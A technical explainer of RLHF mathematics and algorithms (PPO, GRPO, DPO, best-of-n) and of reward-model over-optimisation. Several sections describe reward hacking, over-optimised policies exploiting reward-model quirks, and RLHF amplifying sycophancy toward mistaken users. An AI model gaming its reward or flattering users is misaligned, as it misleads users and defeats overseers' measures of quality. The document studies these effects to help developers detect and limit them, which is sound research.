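If the policy and the reference model are identical, the ratio of their probabilities is 1 for every output and the KL divergence is zero. If every output of the policy is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

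The problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. Multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substitute that into J. The reference model cancels, leaving

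J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is highest when π = π*.

Suppose the reference model gives a long answer to a certain request 30% of the time and a short one 70% of the time, and the two answers are equally good. The reward model scores the long answer 1 point higher, the difference it would learn if labellers chose the long answer 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so let the short answer score 0 and the long one 1. The short answer keeps its weight of 0.7, while the long answer's weight becomes 0.3 × exp(1/β). At β = 1 that is 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815, so the long answer's share rises from 30% to 0.815 / (0.815 + 0.7), or 54%.

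| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Share of long answers | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 30% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 54% | 0.12 nats |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 76% | 0.45 nats |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.99% | 1.20 nats |

The answers at the bottom of the table are no better than those at the top, but there the model almost always writes the kind that labellers only mildly preferred. If the reference model had written both kinds equally often, β = 1 would have reproduced the labellers' 73% exactly, and any smaller β would have exaggerated it.

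The penalty can't prevent this at β = 0.1 because its maximum is too small. A policy that stops giving short answers entirely has a KL divergence of log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, which lowers the objective by 0.12, while the average score rises by 0.7. In general, the penalty is large for writing things the reference model would almost never write and small for no longer writing things it often wrote, which is one reason RLHF can narrow a model's output.

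### Which traits grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. Let g(x, y) measure any trait of a response, such as 1 if it is long and 0 if it is short. Moving from the reference model to the optimum changes the average of g by

E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x).

Shapira and colleagues' β is the inverse of the one used here, so their formula has exp(βr). The proof starts from the average of g under π*, which is E_ref[g · exp(r/β)] / Z, where Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting E_ref[g] leaves the covariance of g and exp(r/β) under the reference model, divided by Z. Optimisation therefore increases a trait's average exactly when the trait correlates positively with exp(r/β) among the reference model's responses.

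In the example at β = 1, the average of exp(r) is 0.3 × 2.718 + 0.7 = 1.515. The covariance is 0.3 × 2.718 − 0.3 × 1.515 = 0.361, and dividing by 1.515 gives 0.238. Adding that to the original 30% gives 54%, as before.

The proof applies to any trait g might measure, wanted or not, such as correctness, politeness, use of bullet points or agreement with a mistaken user. A single training run changes all of these at once. Before training, a developer can predict whether a trait will increase or decrease by sampling responses from the reference model, scoring them and computing the covariance.

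When optimisation is weak (β is large), the average of a trait g changes by roughly Cov_ref(g, r)/β, so for a yes-or-no trait, comparing the average scores of responses with and without it shows whether it will become more common. With stronger optimisation, this comparison can give the wrong answer, because the weight exp(r/β) strongly favours the highest scores. Suppose responses without a trait always score 0, while 90% of responses with it score −1 and 10% score +2. Responses with the trait then score lower on average, at −0.7. If 30% of the reference model's responses have the trait, the optimum at β = 2 lowers that share to 26%, but the optimum at β = 0.5 raises it to 71%, and almost all of those responses score +2.

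For a yes-or-no trait with frequency p under the reference model, the formula contains the factor p(1 − p). Shapira and colleagues point out that when the reference model almost never shows the trait, this factor is close to zero, and so is the amplification. This holds only while exp(r/β) stays moderate. If long answers made up 0.1% of the reference model's output, they would make up 0.3% of the optimum's output at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1. Only a probability of exactly zero rules out amplification, and language models assign some probability to nearly every output.

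### Learning from samples

Computing π* directly is infeasible for a language model because the sum Z(x) runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. Reinforcement learning instead approaches π* by sampling responses.

The average score is Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y), summed over responses y. Its gradient with respect to the policy's weights is Σ r · ∇π, and since ∇π = π · ∇log π, this equals E[r · ∇log π(y|x)]. This is an average over the policy's own responses, so it can be estimated from a batch of them. The vector ∇log π(y|x) points in the direction that most increases the probability of y, and the score scales the step in that direction.

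This estimate is very noisy if it uses the raw score. If every score lies between 7 and 8, each update strongly raises the probability of whichever response was sampled, and it takes a great many samples for good responses to gain on bad ones. Subtracting a baseline b from the score reduces the noise without changing the average gradient, because E[b · ∇log π] = b · ∇Σπ, which is zero since probabilities always sum to 1. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it is positive when a response scores better than expected and negative when it scores worse. The main algorithms differ mostly in how they obtain the baseline.

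### PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, repeats four steps.

1. **Sample.** The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. Developers cap the length, and reward models score cut-off text unpredictably, so Lambert recommends scoring only finished responses and giving the others a penalty.
2. **Score.** The reward model gives each response one score, which PPO credits to the last token. Every token also receives its share of the KL penalty, −β · (log π − log π_ref). If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model 0.2, the difference in logs is 0.92, and at β = 0.1 the token loses 0.09. With the probabilities reversed it would gain 0.09. Averaged over many responses, these sums add up to the KL term in the objective.
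3. **Estimate the advantages.** A further language model, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the reward that actually followed minus that prediction. The usual version, generalised advantage estimation, blends prediction errors over several steps to reduce noise. The value model trains alongside the policy, to make its predictions match what happened.
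4. **Update.** For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. PPO maximises min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), where A is the advantage and clip keeps ρ within the stated range.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when it was sampled. If its advantage is positive, the update raises the probability, but the token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.12. If the advantage is negative, it stops contributing below 0.08. The clip doesn't remove the gradient when the probability has moved in the wrong direction, so later steps can still correct it. Developers typically take one to four gradient steps on a batch before sampling again. On the first step, the ratio of new to old probability is exactly 1 for every token, so the clip has no effect if there is only one step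 per batch.

The clip and the KL penalty both restrain the policy. The clip limits how fast the policy changes by comparing it with its own state a few steps earlier, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the reference model. Even with the clip, a thousand small steps can take the policy very far from where it started.

The early implementations also adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Most current ones leave β fixed.

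PPO is attractive because it assigns credit token by token, so it needn't reinforce every token equally when a good response contains one bad sentence. But this depends on a good enough value model, and Lambert notes that nobody has established best practices for training one from a language model. OpenAI started the value model from the reward model's weights, and Tülu 3 later did the same. PPO is also computationally heavy because it involves four language models at once (policy, reference, reward and value).

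### RLOO and GRPO

A language model can easily answer the same prompt many times, so it can be trained without a value model. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) draws several responses to each prompt and uses the average score of the other responses as the baseline for each. Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1. Each of the others has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. Because no response contributes to its own baseline, the gradient estimate is unbiased. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so RLOO lacks PPO's token-by-token credit assignment.

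Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.

For the same four answers, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO's advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. Without the division by the standard deviation, they would be the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor. GRPO keeps PPO's clip, but it normally puts the KL penalty directly in the loss, whereas RLOO and PPO subtract it from the reward.

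Because of that division, GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the scores. If the four scores were 0.01, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO's advantages would shrink a hundredfold, while GRPO's would be unchanged. Low reward variance, which Razin and colleagues found to slow training under the standard gradient, therefore needn't slow GRPO. But rescaling the scores amounts to changing β, so GRPO in effect gives every prompt its own β, equal to the nominal one times the spread of the scores. When the reward model scores the responses almost equally, GRPO optimises strongly for the small differences, including any that are noise. In the example of long and short answers, the spread starts at 0.46, so a nominal β of 0.04 begins as an effective 0.018. Some developers leave the division out for this reason. The drawback, as Lambert explains, is less weight on hard problems that the policy solves only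 once in many attempts, which may be the most instructive.

A group whose scores are all equal gives no advantage signal to learn from, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) notes. Its runs on mathematics and code used eight responses per prompt and β = 0.04. Equal scores are common with pass-or-fail rewards and rare with a reward model's finely graded ones. For tasks without checkable answers, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes runs that sampled again whenever a group's scores were all equal. They used β = 0.1 and an asymmetric clip, which stopped pushing a token's probability up after a 28% rise or down after a 20% fall. The higher upper limit gives unusual tokens more room to become common.

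GRPO is the algorithm most often seen in 2026. *ABC-Align* (2026) calls it a standard recipe for reasoning models, and developers also use it with learned rewards. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection trained Beam's alignment teacher by running GRPO against a judge model that compared each response with a fixed "anchor" response. Such judges often favour the response that comes first. Reflection kept the response and anchor in the same order for all responses to a given prompt, so the bias shifted every score in the group equally and subtracting the group average cancelled it.

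Reflection's engineers tried other ways of turning judgements into rewards, but plain verdicts on pairs of responses worked best. When the judge scored responses one at a time, each group's scores fell within about a quarter of the available range. When the engineers used the judge's numerical confidence in its preference, that confidence saturated during training, giving nearly the maximum reward for trivial differences or none.

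Very large models have led to further variants. Many of these models are mixtures of experts, which activate only part of the network for each token, and this can make the ratio ρ vary sharply from token to token. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean over the whole response. In PPO and GRPO, clipping can also stop a rare but crucial reasoning step from contributing to the update just as the policy is starting to learn it. Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) clips the ratio but keeps it as a weight on the update, so every token still contributes.

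### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. This changes the distribution of responses users see without changing the model's weights. The new distribution therefore has a KL divergence from the reference model, as any trained policy does.

For years, papers gave that divergence as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.84 nats at n = 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Even if selection always returns the better one, the divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without bound as n increases. For ordinary long responses the formula is close to exact, because the model hardly ever writes the same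 text twice in n tries.

In the example of long and short answers, best-of-n returns a short answer only if all n samples are short, so the share of long answers is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. That share is 76% for best-of-4, the same as for the optimum at β = 0.5, and 99.7% for best-of-16. Leaving the weights unchanged therefore doesn't prevent side effects. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching covariance result for best-of-n, in which a power of the response's rank among the reference model's responses replaces exp(r/β).

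The gains from increasing n level off quickly. The chance that the selected response scores higher than a fresh one from the reference model is at most n/(n + 1), since the fresh response is as likely as any of the other n to be the best. That is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98% for n = 64. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n reached a given win rate with less KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. Best-of-n needs no training run and works with any model that can be sampled, but every answer takes n times as much computation to generate. Lambert says that the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

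Rejection sampling requires that extra computation only once, during training. The developer samples perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, keeps the best and runs SFT on them. Meta did this for Llama 2, and DeepSeek for R1. As a control, Lambert suggests training a second model on responses picked at random from the same samples. If the model trained on the top-scoring responses isn't better, the reward model is adding nothing. He also describes keeping the highest-scoring responses across all prompts instead of the best for each one. That is harder to justify with a Bradley–Terry reward model, because its loss doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. The selection may therefore favour certain prompts rather than better answers.

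### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, comes straight out of the formula for the optimum. Solved for the reward, the formula reads

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x), which nobody could compute, cancels. What remains is the probability of a labeller's choice in terms of the policy alone. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices probable, with the loss

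−log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. The developer needs the comparisons, the policy and the reference model, but no sampling. The developer can also compute the reference model's probabilities in a single pass over the data beforehand, to avoid keeping that model in memory during training.

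In the running example, if 73% of the records favour the long answer, the loss is lowest when the difference inside σ is 1. At β = 1, the ratio of long to short answers must then grow by a factor of 2.718, which raises the long share from 30% to 54%. At β = 0.1, the factor is 22,026 and the share is 99.99%. These numbers match those for reinforcement learning because DPO aims at the same optimum, so DPO still amplifies labellers' tastes even though it has no separate reward model.

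One weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. If both start with a probability of 0.010, and training moves the chosen one to 0.005 and the rejected one to 0.001, the loss improves even though the chosen response has become half as likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, which the data may not cover. Lambert reports that both probabilities commonly fall during DPO, and that the practical consequences aren't well understood. One remedy is to add the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response. Another weakness appears when all the records for a pair prefer the same response. The loss then keeps falling as the gap widens, and β no longer sets a stopping point. Variants such as identity preference optimisation (IPO) and conservative DPO address this. Conservative DPO does so by assuming that some fraction of the labels are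 wrong.

DPO also trains on a fixed set of responses, often written by other models. Tülu 3's developers included some from the model they were training. The OLMo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams, working on two later open models, took the chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the contrast between the two responses matters more than which models they came from.

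Reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO in the comparisons Lambert reviews. He still advises most practitioners to start with DPO, because it is simple and takes few resources to repeat, and because the data and the starting model matter much more than the choice of algorithm. Developers of leading models continue to use DPO for the same reasons, although he expects preference training to shift back towards reinforcement learning as laboratories build up the infrastructure for reasoning models.

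### Where real training departs from the optimum

In the formula for π*, the probabilities for one prompt can change without affecting those for any other. A real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to write longer answers to history questions may also lengthen its answers about cooking. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes exact optimisation and a reward model with unlimited data, and that limited capacity and computation could change its predictions.

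Sampling also limits the policy's progress. A kind of response with a probability of 0.1% turns up in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight responses. The optimal policy at β = 0.1 may produce it 96% of the time, but the policy being trained may take a long time to reach that rate or never reach it. The starting point therefore matters more in practice than the formula suggests. For Beam, successive improvements to the SFT model raised its estimated win rate against a fixed opponent from 24% to 37% before reinforcement learning began. The quality of the SFT model also affected how quickly the policy then improved.

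Most runs stop long before they converge. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes preference training with GRPO that lasted 90 steps. *GOPO* (2026) sets out a more principled way of stopping early. Its researchers measured how far 500 steps moved a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters until they had moved the same distance in KL divergence, which took about half as many steps. When a run stops early, β says little about how far the policy has gone, and the KL divergence has to be measured. (How far it ought to go is a separate question, since quality eventually falls as the proxy reward rises.)

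Some runs have no KL penalty. *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) lists a KL coefficient of zero for a GRPO run on mathematics, and Lambert says many developers of reasoning models have turned the penalty off. As β approaches zero, π* puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. This concentration is tolerable if a program awards 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest, because all correct answers tie and keep their relative frequencies. A reward model rarely gives two responses the same score, so in the limit π* puts all its probability on a single response.

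A small test in *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) shows the difference a penalty makes on preference data. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained using GRPO with no restraint from the reference model, its KL divergence from that model rose throughout, from about 0.25 to 0.74 over 400 iterations. With PPO and a penalty, it settled near 0.43. The paper treats the steady rise under GRPO as a sign of over-optimisation, but the rise alone doesn't show that the responses got worse. The experiment was also partly designed to promote a rival algorithm.

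OpenAI added a term to the InstructGPT objective to recover the performance lost on public benchmarks. The term rewarded the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text, so the optimal policy was somewhat different from π*.

Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that of the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach one near the starting model in KL divergence, even without a KL penalty. The amount a model forgot of its earlier abilities closely tracked this divergence (R² = 0.96), even though they measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task. They then tested whether the advantage over SFT came from learning on the policy's own responses or from pushing down bad ones. Learning on its own responses accounted for all of the advantage, and the negative examples made no discernible difference.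 This is evidence against the idea that RLHF preserves general ability by penalising bad responses.

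## How far to optimise before quality falls

Training against a reward model usually makes a policy better for a while and then worse, even though the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising. Training past this turning point is called over-optimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually worded "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Overfitting looks similar to over-optimisation but has a different cause. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, so a held-out test set exposes it. An over-optimised policy has become better at earning reward, and it may score just as well on new prompts. Lambert explains that the metric itself was never quite right. His examples are wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful than plainer ones, and policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk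 of the reward model's training means they raise the score. Testing the policy on new prompts with the same reward model would not reveal either problem.

### The gold-model experiment

Finding the turning point requires measuring real quality repeatedly during training, which takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always preferring the response it scored higher. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO with no KL penalty or best-of-n, and recorded the gold reward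 throughout.

The gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and found that two simple formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy. The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but β is the KL coefficient in this report.) The square root makes sense because, for small changes to the policy, the reward grows in proportion to the change while the KL divergence grows with its square.

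The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested the formula at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and its predictions held up. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d.

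With a = 1 and b = 0.2, round numbers chosen for illustration, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n of about 1,400. The gain at the peak is 1.25 standard deviations of the gold reward. Best-of-16 already gains 0.99, about four fifths as much, and by best-of-60,000 the gain has fallen to 1.16.

If x is the ratio of d to its value at the peak, the gain as a share of its maximum is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning. Neither expression depends on a or b.

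| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of best gain, best-of-n | Share of best gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Optimising past the peak in quality by a given factor reduces quality more than stopping short of it by the same factor, so a developer who is unsure where the peak lies should stop early.

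Gold reward peaked higher with larger proxies. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was about the same for every proxy, while b shrank steadily as the proxy grew. More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000, below which reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but going over the same 2,000 four times didn't help at all. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same.

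PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. A KL limit that suits one method therefore won't suit the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals real quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. The share of any proxy gain that is real equals

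Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, a proxy gain of 2 brings a real gain of 1, so optimisation is wasteful but never lowers quality.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where extra length helps. They think *b* mostly reflects this failure, while random error lowers *a* below the slope of the proxy reward. They also considered policies that actively manipulate the reward model. They thought their own models were too weak to do this, but warned that the formulas might not hold for stronger ones.

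The gold reward also comes from a model, and that model can score a wrong answer above the right one. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked a sentence about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the right answer's. The experiment measures how far the proxies depart from the gold model, so it misses any further difference between the gold model and what people want.

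### Over-optimisation with real preference data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, devised a check that needs no gold model. They split Anthropic's human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised the policy against one and used the other only to score the results. The two scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other did. Larger reward models were less prone to this than smaller ones.

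This test can miss problems because both reward models learned from the same kind of data and may share mistakes. A policy can exploit a shared mistake without opening a gap between the scores. Bai and colleagues considered it more rigorous to have people compare snapshots from different points in training. When they did this, people's preferences didn't match the reward model's predictions.

They also found that one run can be past the point of peak quality on some prompts and short of it on others. An early policy had over-optimised its responses to people trying to provoke harmful output, while its responses to ordinary requests could probably still have improved, a difference that a single average score would have hidden.

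DPO over-optimises as well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, and a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. When β was small, most runs of the largest model peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

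The size of the policy did matter here. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is in effect a larger reward model. This may be why the result differs from that of Gao and colleagues.

Part of the trouble is that very different policies can minimise the DPO loss. Suppose the starting model finds A and B equally likely, one record prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and a third response, C, appears in no record. The loss is lowest for any policy that keeps A and B equally likely. One such policy splits its responses evenly between A and B, and another writes C nearly every time. The usual training statistics also don't help detect the decline in quality. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the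 same size, accuracy at ranking the preference pairs had no clear relationship to summary quality.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

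They derive this from a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The formula combines two separate limits. A policy with a KL budget of K can't gain more than σ√(2K), however much its developer knows about the rewards. The data impose the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and they provide no information about the rest. The most anyone can do is pick the best of those 2pM responses. If rewards are normally distributed, its reward is typically about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the average. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with suitably chosen comparisons, a policy can achieve a gain that grows in the same way.

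If the prompts overlap fully (p = 1), the limit on the gain with 10,000 comparisons is 4.45σ, since log(20,001) is 9.9. With 300,000 comparisons, log(600,001) is 13.3 and the limit is 5.16σ. Thirty times as much data therefore raises the limit by about 16%. If only one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt (p = 0.001), the same increase raises the limit by 45%, but only from 2.47σ to 3.58σ.

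The law also suggests setting the budget K to about log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one gains nothing. In the theory, exceeding this budget does no harm because the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data. Real reward models are less accurate than that, so exceeding the budget can lower quality.

To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold reward. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the larger proxies, the √log M line explained 98.9% and 97.2%.

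These results leave little doubt that returns to extra data diminish sharply. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, since a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy. When the researchers added noise by changing about a third of the labels, log M fitted that proxy slightly better than √log M did. They always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, and some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Since PPO uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, 10 or 13 nats shouldn't serve as a stopping point for a PPO run.

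### KL penalty or early stopping

The KL penalty is the usual way to limit optimisation, but it may do no more than stopping earlier would. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in their PPO runs, larger penalties made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence. At any given divergence, however, the gold reward was the same as without a penalty and the proxy reward was higher, so the penalty only widened the gap between them.

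Lambert takes the opposite view, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence, though the policy may need more training steps to reach it. He cites no experiment. Gao and colleagues measured the effect, but only in one setting, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and they caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Until someone repeats the experiment on current models, it seems safest to use the penalty to slow the policy's drift and not to rely on it to raise peak quality. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001, and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty amounted to less than 0.1 points of reward. They thought it might be wholly unnecessary.

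Early stopping means saving the policy at intervals, measuring the quality of each version and keeping the best. It requires no extra training, but it does require repeated measurements. Gao and colleagues' result on policy size may reduce how many are needed for a large policy. If small and large policies reach peak quality at the same KL divergence against the same reward model, a developer can find that point with a small policy and stop the large one there. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, though, so the large run still needs its own checks.

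### Better reward models

The other approach is to make the reward harder to exploit, for example by using an ensemble of reward models trained separately from different random starting points. Suppose three models score a response at 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5. The average is 1.1, but a cautious developer can use the minimum, −0.5, so that the policy earns a high reward only when all three models score its response highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles in a gold-model experiment like Gao and colleagues' and found that they reduced overoptimisation. The same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded more cautiously that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. An ensemble doesn't protect against mistakes that all its members make, and members trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some.

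Fresh comparisons can correct shared mistakes, because people judge the responses that exploit those mistakes. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies roughly every week, using comparisons of the latest policies' responses. In a controlled test, they trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from the original data and another using the same number drawn equally from three successive stages of collection. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy's responses. The newer comparisons were harder for the final reward model, which ranked 74% of pairs correctly in the original data but only 67% in the newest. Training also makes a policy's responses less varied, so Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from several snapshots of the policy at once.

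Gao and colleagues used their formula to calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b·d·log k to the gain. The gain at the single-round peak is b·d, so three rounds would add 1.1 times that amount and more than double the gain. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the researchers expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulation, again with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimisation than continuing from the latest policy.

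A newer idea is to update the reward model during the run. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes frequent, lightweight updates that use information from the policy, so that the policy can't exploit the same weakness throughout training.

### When a KL limit is not enough

A limit on KL divergence works only if extremely high scores are rare enough under the reference model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the limit can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

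Suppose the reference model produces a response scoring 1,000 or more once in a million tries. A policy that does so once in a thousand tries, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises the average score by about 1 with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats. If the reference model produces scores of a million once in a trillion tries, a policy can get the same increase by producing them once in a million tries, with a divergence of about 0.00001 nats. Using still higher scores reduces the divergence further, so there is no limit on the average reward available at a tiny KL divergence. If those scores are errors, the responses are on average no better than the reference model's. With a light tail, where the probability of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, raising the average by 1 using scores of 1,000 requires a divergence of about 1 nat.

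The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find one. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of real quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's quality grow without bound. In practice the error doesn't seem to be independent, since the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves would be hard to explain if it were.

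The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores of random text and of a chat model's responses mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. A policy that wrote the best of these 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, while its KL divergence from the reference model would rise by 13.35 nats. Neither reward model is recent, and newer ones also give high scores to some nonsense, such as the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers. Such nonsense endangers a KL-limited run only if the reference model is likely enough to write it. A simple precaution is to cap the score of any single response, since a bounded reward can't have a heavy tail.

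### What to log, and when to stop

A developer can't use the proxy reward alone to decide when to stop training, because it rises both before and after quality peaks. A useful log also includes measurements that the policy isn't being trained to improve.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward for each type of prompt | Rises much faster for one type | None by itself |
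| KL divergence from the reference model | Well above earlier runs at the same step | Passes the level at which comparable runs peaked |
| Score from a reward model trained on separate comparisons | Falls behind the proxy reward | Declines over several checks |
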